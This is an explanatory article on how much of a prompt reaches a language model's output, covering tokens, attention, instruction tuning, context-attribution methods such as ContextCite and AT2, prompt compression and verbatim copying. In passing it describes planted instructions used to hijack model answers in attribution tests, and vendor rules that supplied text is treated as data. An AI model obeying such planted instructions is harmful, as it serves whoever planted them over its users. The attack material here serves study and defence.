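# How much of a prompt's content reaches a language model's output: verbatim copying, paraphrase, ignored instructions and compressed answers

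## What a prompt contains and how a model turns it into text

A large language model is a computer program that receives a text, the prompt, and writes more text to follow it, the output. The prompt is usually longer than the user realizes, because the company behind the application has often put its own instructions before the question, and the application may add documents, search results or earlier turns of the conversation. Some of this material appears in the output, some influences the output without appearing in it, and some has no noticeable effect.

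### The parts of a prompt

Take an online furniture shop that uses a model to help its staff with the mail. The shop's developer has given the model three rules: answer in French, use at most 50 words, do not mention prices. A clerk pastes in a letter from a customer, Helen Marsh:

> I ordered a walnut desk from you on March 3 and paid €420 for it. It came on Thursday with one leg split along the grain. I don't want my money back. Please send me a new leg before the 20th, when my daughter moves in.

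Under the letter the clerk types a question: what is this customer asking for? A model might write:

> La cliente demande un nouveau pied pour son bureau en noyer, livré avec un pied fendu. Elle en a besoin avant le 20 et ne souhaite pas de remboursement.

In English, the customer is asking for a new leg for her walnut desk, which came with a split leg. She needs it before the 20th and does not want a refund.

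The word "prompt" covers the three rules, the clerk's question and the letter. The rules are the system prompt, which a developer or operator writes. It usually comes first, and the user often can't see it. The question is the user message. The letter is supplied data, meaning text for the model to use rather than instructions to carry out.

AI companies divide prompts in slightly different ways. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, defines a prompt as a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI keeps the system role for itself, so the shop's rules would go into a developer message. The user role holds what end users type and serves as a catch-all for data, and the tool role holds the results of programs the model calls, such as a web search. (These are the roles of October 2025; OpenAI updated the document again in August 2026, according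 to its *Model Release Notes*.) Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the Claude models, calls the businesses that typically write the system prompt "operators", and calls documents and search results "conversational inputs".

Both companies want their models to treat supplied text as information. Anthropic writes that if a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but should not follow them directly. OpenAI gives quoted text and tool results no authority by default. The model should therefore treat Marsh's "please send me a new leg" as information about what Marsh wants rather than follow it. Rules like the shop's third one are ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of an airline whose system prompt forbids discussing current weather. A new employee would probably assume that the rule is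 meant to avoid seeming to predict delays.

### Tokens and probabilities

All these parts reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, either a word or part of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual size at 50,000 to 200,000. An algorithm builds this vocabulary from a large body of text according to how often strings of characters occur, so common words get their own entries and rare ones are split into several tokens. "Desk" is probably one token, and "remboursement" may well be several. The shop's second rule is harder to follow than it looks because it sets a limit in words, and tokens do not line up with words.

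The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, has a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. The shop's prompt would take up a little over a hundred. Text that does not fit in the window cannot affect the output. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the window, OpenAI shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts were removed.

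Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, write this as

$$\mathbf{v} = p(x_{T+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_T; \theta)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_T$ are the tokens so far, $x_{T+1}$ is the next token, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. The result $\mathbf{v}$ is the next-token distribution, a long list of probabilities that add up to 1. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

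The model's own words thus become part of its input. Once it has written "La cliente", its input contains the system prompt, the letter, the question and those two French words. More French is then likely to follow almost regardless of the rule, so the rule affects the end of the answer partly by affecting the beginning.

Many current models also write out reasoning before the visible answer. According to Anthropic, this "thinking" is on by default in Claude Opus 5, and its text is left out of the response unless the developer asks for a summary. The clerk would then read only the last part of what the model wrote, and something in Marsh's letter could affect the answer through reasoning the clerk never sees.

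How the software draws the token matters too. It can always take the most probable one, which makes the output repeatable but tends to make it dull. More often it draws at random according to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature, $\tau$. The adjustment raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 again. Suppose that after "La cliente" only three continuations were possible, with the invented probabilities in the middle row:

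| Temperature | demande (asks for) | souhaite (would like) | veut (wants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

A low temperature concentrates sampling on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it across more tokens. Developers cannot always choose the temperature. Claude Opus 5, for example, rejects any request that sets it to a value other than the default. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce different outputs, so a single answer is one of many the model could have given.

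### Attention

A model uses the prompt through attention, the operation by which each position in the text draws on earlier positions. The model first turns every token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. It then computes three more vectors from each one, called the query, the key and the value. Barolo describes the query as the information a token needs, the key as what it offers, and the value as the information it actually provides.

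To update a given position, the model multiplies that position's query with the key of each earlier position, and with its own. A good match yields a high score. The model converts the scores into weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to 1, and uses them to form a weighted sum of the values:

$$\text{update}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \, \text{value}_j$$

Suppose the output so far ends in "un nouveau". If the query at that point matches the key at "leg" in Marsh's letter, "leg" might get a weight of 0.4 and "grain" a weight of 0.001. The value vector for "leg" then dominates the sum and makes "pied" a likely next word.

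Models repeat this operation many times. Each layer contains several attention heads, each with its own way of computing queries, keys and values, and Barolo gives a range of 12 to more than 100 layers for current models. Training, rather than explicit design, determines what each head does. Some heads come to attend to neighboring words, others link verbs to distant subjects, and some specialize in copying earlier tokens into the output. After attention, each layer passes the vector at every position through another network of its own, then adds the result to that vector. After the last layer, the vector at the last position gives the next-token distribution.

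No step in this process guarantees that a given part of the prompt will affect the output. A conventional program could enforce the shop's third rule with a line of code that deletes every price from the answer. In a language model, the rule is a few tokens in the row, and the weights on those tokens can stay close to zero throughout. Even when the weights are large, the values they bring in may only shift the probabilities of tokens that were very unlikely to be chosen. Shifting the probability of a relevant token often doesn't change the answer either. If the rule lowers the probability of a euro sign at some point in the answer from 2% to 0.1%, about 98 out of 100 answers would have had no euro sign there even without the rule.

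Attention weights can get very small but are not normally exactly zero, so in principle almost any change to the prompt slightly changes the model's output probabilities. Researchers have several formal measures of influence, and whether such a small change counts depends on the measure.

### Why models follow instructions at all

If the architecture does not make a model follow rules, training has to. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model treats an instruction as text to continue. Given the clerk's question, it might add a second question, as though the letter came from a reading-comprehension test. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), a paper on the next training stage, describes a "fundamental mismatch" between next-token prediction and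 the goal of following instructions.

That next stage, instruction tuning, uses a far smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses. The objective is nearly the same, as the model learns to predict each token of the response from the instruction and the preceding response tokens (*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, 2025). But the responses now follow the instructions, so a model that ignores the instructions predicts the responses badly, and training adjusts its parameters until the instructions affect its predictions. This effect is indirect, so if the sample responses would have been the same without a certain rule, training does little to connect that rule to the model's output.

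*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes two early successes. FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model tuned on more than 60 tasks, each with a plain-language instruction, outperformed the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks of types absent from its training. People also preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which had only 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT's developers started with human-written responses, roughly 13,000 by Barolo's count, and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank several responses to the same prompt. The developers train a second model to predict those rankings, then adjust the language model to make responses with high predicted rankings more probable.

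Both methods make a model more likely to follow an instruction, but neither guarantees that it will. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company's models "do not yet fully reflect" the behavior it wants, partly because no training process can cover every situation and partly because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new setting.

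### Presence, influence and recoverability

How much of the shop's prompt "got through" to the French answer could refer to presence, influence or recoverability. Presence means that prompt content appears in the output, word for word or reworded, as Marsh's split leg does in "pied fendu". Influence means that changing or removing part of the prompt would have changed the output or its probability. Without the first rule, for example, the answer would probably have been in English. Recoverability is how well someone who sees only the output can work out what the prompt said. A stranger could reconstruct most of Marsh's complaint from the French answer, but not the €420 she paid.

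Part of a prompt can affect the answer without appearing in it. The name Helen is absent from the answer, but it is presumably the reason for the feminine "cliente". The effect of the rule about prices is harder to judge. The answer complies with it, but the clerk did not ask about money, so the model might have left the price out anyway. To find out, one would have to remove the rule and see what the model writes.

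Recoverability comes in degrees, and the unit for it is the bit. One bit is the information in one answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin came up heads. Now suppose a bent coin lands heads 80% of the time. A report of "heads" is hardly news and carries $\log_2(1/0.8) = 0.32$ bits. "Tails" is more surprising and carries $\log_2(1/0.2) = 2.32$ bits, but it comes up only one time in five. The average is $0.8 \times 0.32 + 0.2 \times 2.32 = 0.72$ bits. This average is the entropy of the coin, and for any probability $p$ of heads the formula is

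$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

So $H(0.5) = 1$ bit and $H(0.8) = 0.72$ bits, while a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. (In computing, "bit" also means a stored 0 or 1. Recording one toss of the bent coin takes up a whole stored bit, although the toss yields only 0.72 bits of information on average.)

With more than two possible outcomes, the formula has one term for each. The three French verbs in the table have an entropy of 1.30 bits at temperature 1, 0.86 bits at 0.5 and 1.50 bits at 2. Only the temperature differs between the rows, so the extra uncertainty at high temperature comes from the random draw, and a reader does not learn more about the prompt from an answer written that way.

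## Three ways content can reach the output, and how each is measured

Anyone who has the prompt and the output can check for presence by comparing the two texts, without running the model. Influence is how part of a prompt affects the model's probabilities, so measuring it requires the model and at least one altered prompt. Recoverability depends on every prompt that could have led to the output, because a reader who sees only the output has to choose among them.

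Write $x$ for the prompt, $c$ for one part of it, $x \setminus c$ for the prompt without that part, and $y$ for the output. The part $c$ influences $y$ if $p(y \mid x)$ differs from $p(y \mid x \setminus c)$. Since nearly every part passes this test, researchers report the size of the difference. For recoverability the relevant quantity is the probability of a prompt given the output, which follows from Bayes' rule:

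$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, p(x)}{\sum_{x'} p(y \mid x')\, p(x')}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability the reader gave prompt $x$ before seeing the output, and the sum is over all candidate prompts. A prompt is easy to recover if it makes the output much more probable than the other plausible candidates do.

### Cases that separate the three

The furniture shop's answer is in French because of a rule that the answer never mentions. Most format rules similarly influence the output without appearing in it.

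Conversely, content in a prompt can appear in the output without having much influence on it. *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models* (Flemings, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical prompt that contains John Doe's street address. If the model writes the address when a user asks for it, and still writes it after someone deletes it from the prompt, then the model knew the address from training. Someone who compared only the original prompt and the output would wrongly conclude that the prompt had leaked.

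Two different prompts can also produce the same text. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, gave the model Pythia-6.9B a passage ending in "Robert Humanick of Slant Magazine wrote" and an opening quotation mark. The model continued with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." A search program then found a ten-token string of near-gibberish, including the fragments "Ryan" and "critics", that produced exactly the same sentence. A reader can't tell from the sentence which prompt came before it or whether the magazine's name made any difference.

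Presence is the easiest of the three to measure. Flemings and colleagues count the answers in which at least half the tokens come directly from the supplied text. They also count the answers with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5, where ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Summarization researchers have two finer measures. Coverage measures how much of a summary consists of copied fragments, and density measures how long those fragments are.

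### Removing one part at a time

The basic test of influence is leave-one-out ablation. The researcher keeps the model's original answer fixed, removes one part of the prompt, and has the model compute how probable that same answer would now be. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of a part as

$$\text{score}(c) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x \setminus c)$$

A score of 0 means removing the part did not change the probability of the answer. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means the part doubled that probability, and a negative score means the part made the answer less likely.

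The method also works for single words and phrases. The table below applies it to the shop's prompt, with invented probabilities. The first target is "La", the opening word of the answer. The second is a later phrase, "avant le 20" (before the 20th), whose probability is calculated given all the words the model had written before it. A phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, for example 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36.

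| Prompt | Probability of "La" | Score | Probability of "avant le 20" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.60 | | 0.36 | |
| Without the rule to answer in French | 0.006 | 4.61 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Without the last sentence of the letter | 0.60 | 0 | 0.0002 | 7.50 |
| Without the rule against prices | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

The last sentence of Marsh's letter, which contains the date, makes "avant le 20" 1,800 times as probable. The rule to answer in French has a large measured effect on the first word but almost none on "avant le 20". The rule still influences that phrase through the earlier words, which the test holds constant.

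Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in *CONTEXTCITE*, using an answer that gives a man's birth year as 1990 and then his age as 34. The age follows from the previous sentence of the answer, so the test may find no source for it in the prompt. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this by tracing the answer to the earlier turns of the conversation it depends on, then tracing those turns to their own sources. With the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the share of true sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%.

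The scores also link how much a piece of content influences the output to how easily a reader can recover it. In the table, the rule makes "La" 100 times as probable. Suppose a reader knows the rest of the prompt and thinks the shop is equally likely to have such a rule or not. After seeing "La", this reader should put the odds at 100 to 1 in favor of the rule. A reader who doesn't know the rest can infer much less, because a letter in French in the prompt would explain the answer just as well. This is one reason prompt inversion, the reconstruction of a prompt from the output, is harder than the scores suggest.

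Another way to run an ablation is to have the model write new answers and count how many change. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example using an arithmetic problem about workers assembling a puzzle, with five new answers for each removal. Removing the requirement to convert the units changed all five answers, while removing an instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one changed none. The problem can't be solved without the size of the puzzle and the workers' speeds, but removing them changed only one answer, because the model used small generic numbers that happened to match its original answer. Counting changed answers can therefore miss influence that the probabilities would probably reveal.

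The subtraction also works for a whole prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares $\log p(y \mid x)$, the log-probability of a response given the prompt, with $\log p(y)$, its log-probability without the prompt. The responses come from instruction datasets rather than from the model itself. For one Llama model tuned on the Tulu 3 dataset, the prompts raised the average log-probability of that dataset's responses from about −223 to −126. For Qwen2.5-7B, they raised it from −267 to −189. So even with the complete prompt, more than half of the uncertainty about the exact wording remained. Averaged over many prompts and responses, the difference between the two log-probabilities approximates the mutual information between prompt and response, which limits how much any reader could recover about one from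 the other.

The main practical drawback of leave-one-out ablation is the amount of computation it needs. A context with 100 sentences takes 101 runs of the model, one for the complete text and one for each removal. Liu and colleagues store and reuse intermediate results for the text before the removed sentence, which saves about half the computation. They also test whole paragraphs before individual sentences, and use a small model in place of a large one. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Together, these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times as fast. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) examines how many model calls are needed to approximate all the scores at once with a provable guarantee.

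### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, removes many sentences at once. It has five steps:

1. Split the supplied text into sentences, and keep the model's answer, or one statement from it, fixed.
2. Draw a random subset of the sentences, keeping each with probability 1/2, and have the model compute the probability $p$ of the fixed answer given only that subset. Repeat this, typically 32 times.
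3. Convert each probability to $g = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value, whereas $p$ has to stay between 0 and 1.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts $g$ from the list of sentences kept.
5. Read off the weight of each sentence as its score.

With $v_{ji} = 1$ if subset $j$ contains sentence $i$ and 0 otherwise, the fourth step looks for the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

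$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(g_j - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The first term measures the prediction error over the $n$ subsets. The second penalizes nonzero weights, so the fit gives most sentences a weight of exactly zero. This technique, known as LASSO, suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. It also keeps the number of runs low, since the number needed grows mainly with how many sentences matter and only slowly with the length of the text. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Two of those sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

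Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarize. They measured how much the probability of the answer fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of new random removals. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out ablation, attention weights, gradients (the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input vectors) and similarity of meaning.

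These tests use removals to judge a method that is itself based on removals. A more independent check used texts with a planted instruction meant to hijack the answer, so the text responsible was already known. For Llama-3-8B, the planted text got the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks. For Phi-3-mini, the rates were 90% and 85% on two small sets of about twenty attacks each. One miss involved an article on a pool player with a planted instruction to talk about 10-ball, where the answer and its probability changed only slightly.

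Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the sentences around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. The removed sentence's score then combines the effect of losing one fact with the effect of introducing a false one.

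### When two sentences say the same thing

Suppose Marsh had added a postscript repeating that she needs the leg before the 20th. With invented numbers again, "avant le 20" might have a probability of 0.36 with both sentences, 0.35 with either one alone and 0.0002 with neither. Removing both sentences gives a score of 7.50, but leave-one-out ablation gives each sentence only 0.03, which wrongly suggests that the date in the letter hardly mattered.

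A common remedy is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. *TracLLM* (2025) describes the usual way to estimate it, which is to add the parts to an empty context one by one, in many random orders, and average the change each part makes. In the example, whichever of the two sentences is added first makes a change of 7.47 and the other makes a change of 0.03, so each averages 3.75 and their credits add up to the joint effect. But an exact calculation has to cover every subset of sentences, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional sentence. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared Shapley values with leave-one-out on the same underlying model and found leave-one-out faster but less robust to duplicated sentences.

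About a quarter of ContextCite's random subsets lack both sentences, so its data include the joint effect, but a linear model cannot represent the fact that either sentence alone is enough. An ordinary linear fit to the four cases would give each sentence a weight of about 4 and wrongly predict a large drop from removing just one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention this weakness and advise users to set aside a few removals to check the predictions.

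Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repeated text deserves no credit. In their example, person A tells a visitor to turn left for the café, B repeats this, and C gives different directions. They think an explanation of the left turn should credit A and give B almost no credit. Their proposed score measures how much information a part of the prompt provides about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. But they also prove that two exact duplicates both score zero, so if A and B use the same words, A gets no credit either. The score is useful for measuring what only one part contributes, but it can miss other text that the answer depends on.

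Repetition is common enough in real documents to matter. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a filter that masks each element of a page in turn, picks the one whose removal makes the answer least probable, and discards ambiguous cases. The filter kept 78 of 115 questions whose answer appeared once on the page, but only 11 of 30 whose answer appeared more than once. A benchmark built with such a filter would make single removals look more reliable than they are. Repetition may be rarer within paragraphs. When Liu and colleagues added up the scores of the sentences in a paragraph, the totals correlated at 0.97 with the effect of removing the whole paragraph, but their test would not have caught copies in different paragraphs.

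### What the model already knew

Flemings and colleagues developed their measure, context influence, to estimate how much private information an answer gives away. For each token $y_t$ of the answer, it compares the probability with and without a stretch $c$ of the supplied text:

$$\text{influence}(c) = \sum_t \big|\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x \setminus c, y_{<t})\big|$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before that token, and $c$ can be anything from one token to the entire document. The absolute values prevent tokens that become more likely from cancelling out tokens that become less likely, which can happen in a leave-one-out score for the whole answer. Tokens the model would have written from its own knowledge add little to the sum.

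The main experiment compared two models with 1.3 billion parameters each. GPT-Neo had seen abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, during training, and OPT had not. Each wrote 1,000 answers of up to 50 tokens to medical questions, with a PubMed abstract in the prompt. GPT-Neo copied slightly more, with 54 answers that took at least half their tokens directly from the abstract, against 47 for OPT. But the abstracts influenced GPT-Neo less, with an average influence of 38.8 against 45.7. Both gaps widened with a decoding method that amplifies the effect of the supplied text. GPT-Neo then copied at least half the tokens in 206 answers, against 151 for OPT, and average influence was 77.9 for GPT-Neo and 98.0 for OPT.

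GPT-Neo's training on PubMed is a plausible explanation, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for it. GPT-Neo is also lower on news summaries in one of the paper's tables, at 77.9 against 85.2, and training on medical abstracts can't explain that gap. In another table, the two models have the same figure. Flemings and colleagues also note that the measure is smaller for a more confident model. In their comparison of Llama 3 8B with its instruction-tuned version, the average influence of the abstracts rose from 37.0 to 66.4, which fits the purpose of instruction tuning.

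Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, do not accept that known facts should score near zero. They describe a prompt with a passage of software documentation which correctly states that a command works in version 1 of a program. If the model already knows this, removing the passage changes nothing, and a system that relies on the scores may discard the evidence a user needs to check the answer. They trained models on a collection of cybersecurity texts and compared how four attribution methods ranked the passages of a prompt before and after this training. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

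Trinh and colleagues regard this instability as a failure, but scores that measure influence should change when the model no longer needs the passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, the search for what caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, the search for what supports it. Trinh and colleagues mostly want corroborative attribution, which removal tests can't be expected to provide.

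Known facts pose a harder problem, because a model may take an answer from the prompt even when it could have produced the same answer from memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes, small classifiers trained to identify an answer's source from the model's internal state. When both memory and the supplied passage were sufficient, the probes classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the passage. If those classifications are correct, removing the passage would often leave the answer unchanged even though the model had been using it. The probes also make mistakes, and they did worse when the answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage.

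### Why attention weights are not enough

Attention weights are an unreliable measure of the prompt's influence on the output, although the model draws on the prompt through attention and computes the weights anyway. Even a heavily weighted value vector may barely change the next-token probabilities. After the first few layers, the vector at each position also contains information from other positions, so a large weight on "grain" in Marsh's letter could be bringing in information about the leg. Attention heads also have different functions. In the ContextCite tests, attention averaged over all heads did nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but quite poorly for Phi-3-mini, and a user could not have predicted this difference from the weights alone.

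*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) illustrates the problem with a football report. Asked about the shortest of a kicker's three field goals, the model mentioned all three in its answer. One attention head attended strongly to the three distances in the report, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. A seemingly arbitrary token had the highest average attention across all heads.

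Their method, AT2, learns which heads to rely on. The score of a part $c$ is a weighted sum of the attention it receives,

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{h} \theta_h \, \text{Attn}_h(c)$$

where $h$ runs over all heads in all layers, $\text{Attn}_h(c)$ is the attention from the answer to that part in head $h$, and $\theta_h$ is a learned coefficient. To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 training examples, made 32 random removals in each, and adjusted $\theta$ until the scores predicted the effects of the removals as well as possible. This costs about as much as 64,000 runs of the model, but it happens only once. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

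On summaries and questions, AT2 did about as well as ContextCite with many removals, even for a Phi model on which averaged attention again did badly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the specific task. Attention weights evidently contain information about influence, but extracting it requires ablations, and any errors in the ablations carry over to AT2.

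### How much of a prompt can go

Rakotonirina and colleagues measured how much text they could delete from a prompt without changing the output. They gave Pythia-6.9B 208 passages from Wikipedia, averaging 39 tokens, and had it write short continuations, always choosing the most probable token. Then they deleted one token at a time, as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. On average they could delete 61% of the tokens, often leaving text that read like a telegram. Function words and punctuation were the easiest to delete, while the last token before the continuation could almost never be deleted. For OLMo-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, the figure was about 54%.

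The experiment shows that a much shorter prompt with the same output often exists, but it doesn't show that models ignore 61% of what people write. Many different sets of tokens might be deletable, just as either of Marsh's two sentences about the date could be deleted, but not both. The deleted tokens may well have changed the probabilities without changing which token was most likely. The order of the remaining tokens mattered, since shuffling them destroyed the continuation. The continuations averaged only eight tokens, and the passages contained no instructions. The study also kept only passages for which the search program had found a ten-token substitute, which probably favored continuations that need little from the prompt.

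Developers also shorten prompts on purpose, which is called prompt compression. In one experiment, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer questions about Wikipedia articles that averaged 103 sentences, used ContextCite to find the sentences that mattered most, and asked again with only those. Accuracy improved when they kept anywhere from 8 to 128 sentences. Pruning with AT2 also improved answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two passages among several irrelevant ones. Removing the text would not have helped if it had no influence on the answers, so it must have been distracting the model.

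Both methods have to run the model on the full text before they can shorten it, and the shortened text is only good for one question. Removing the €420 from Marsh's letter would not affect the French answer, but that figure is the only part of the letter that matters if the clerk next asks how much she paid.

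## Verbatim copying

If the clerk asks the model to quote the sentence in which Marsh gives her deadline, the model has to predict that sentence token by token, like any other text. It can't duplicate the stored characters as a word processor would, so the chance of a mistake grows with the length of the quotation. If a model gets each token right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it copies $N$ tokens without a mistake with probability $q^N$. At 99.9% per token, the chance of a perfect copy is 98% for a sentence of 20 tokens, 37% for 1,000 tokens and 2% for 4,000. Most tests of copying accept only a perfect copy, so a model can score badly on them while getting nearly every token right.

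### Induction heads

Much of the copying in a language model depends on attention heads known as induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, use the example of "waxwing", a bird whose name splits into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Take the text "waxwing and w", leaving out the spaces:

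| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | w | ax | wing | and | w |
| Token before it | | w | ax | wing | and |

The process takes two heads in different layers. In an early layer, one head attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about the previous token to the current position's vector. The last row of the table shows this information. In a later layer, the induction head's query at position 5 matches the key of any position that came right after a "w", which here is only position 2. The value there contains "ax", so the head raises the probability of "ax". Once the model has written "ax", the head matches position 3 in the same way and raises the probability of "wing".

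This works for gibberish as well as for words, because the search doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. It also doesn't depend on an instruction to copy, and it has no built-in stopping point, so after the second "wing" the head would promote "and" again. Other parts of the model have to determine whether to copy and when to stop.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Feucht and colleagues found that models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word at once. They compare the two types of head to two routes that psychologists describe in reading, one from letters to sounds and one directly from a written word to its meaning. Brain injuries can damage the first route but spare the second. One patient with this kind of damage read "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

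To find attention heads that copy whole words, the researchers gave a model a string of random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, then the same random tokens and the word's first token. The correct continuation is the word's second token. They made a corrupted version of this prompt by replacing everything in the first half with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy. They ran the model on the corrupted version but swapped in one head's output from the intact version, at the position just before the word begins. An ordinary induction head at that position carries the word's first token, so if the swap made the second token more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole word. To find the ordinary heads, which they call token induction heads, they used random tokens in place of the word and measured the probability of the next token.

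They did this for every head in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, using 1,024 names and terms. Most of the heads that scored highest on one measure did not score highest on the other. The two types also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window", while its concept heads attend to "ane" because models tend to gather the meaning of a word at its last token.

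The next experiment was an ablation. The prompts contained a list of ten words followed by a matching list to complete, such as their translations, and Feucht and colleagues disabled the highest-scoring heads of one type by replacing their outputs with averages. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
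| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Write English words in capitals | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Gets much worse |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because either route is enough to copy them. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear when the token heads were disabled.

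Feucht and colleagues had Llama-2-7b copy a literary sentence, which it did perfectly. They then disabled 32 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, choosing token heads, which copy exact tokens. Where the original has "in many cases have caught myself borrowing a kind of opalescent light", the model now wrote "I have caught myself many times borrowing from his fiery orb". It also dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". With the same number of heads disabled, Llama-3-8b copied a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. These are individual examples rather than a measured rate, and Feucht and colleagues chose to disable 32 heads because that number shows the effect without stopping the copying altogether. Still, the examples suggest that a model copying a text can produce a paraphrase when the heads that copy exact tokens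 fail.

Concept heads seem to carry meanings that aren't tied to any one language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child". Heads of this type could plausibly explain how the "leg" in Marsh's letter became "pied".

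### How well models copied in 2026

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models in June 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. Two of the tests used strings built from only two symbols, with lengths from 128 to 4,095 and 50 strings for each doubling of length. In one test, each symbol was "a" with probability 95% and otherwise "b". In the other, the researchers started with one digit and repeatedly wrote the string twice with a random digit in between, so 0 might become 010, then 0101010, then 010101000101010. The third test, which was closer to ordinary work, required the model to turn 200 to 500 simulated measurements, such as the positions of a pendulum, into a Python list.

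All five models did worse as the input got longer, and their accuracy often fell well below 50%. Even the longest strings fill only a small part of a current context window, so running out of space doesn't explain the errors.

Wen and colleagues chose these strings because they are repetitive. The simulated measurements repeat exactly every 2 to 10 values, which real measurements rarely do. To test whether repetition caused the copying errors, they built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols, then flipped each symbol with a probability between 2% and 30%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus all copied the strings more accurately when the flips left fewer blocks intact.

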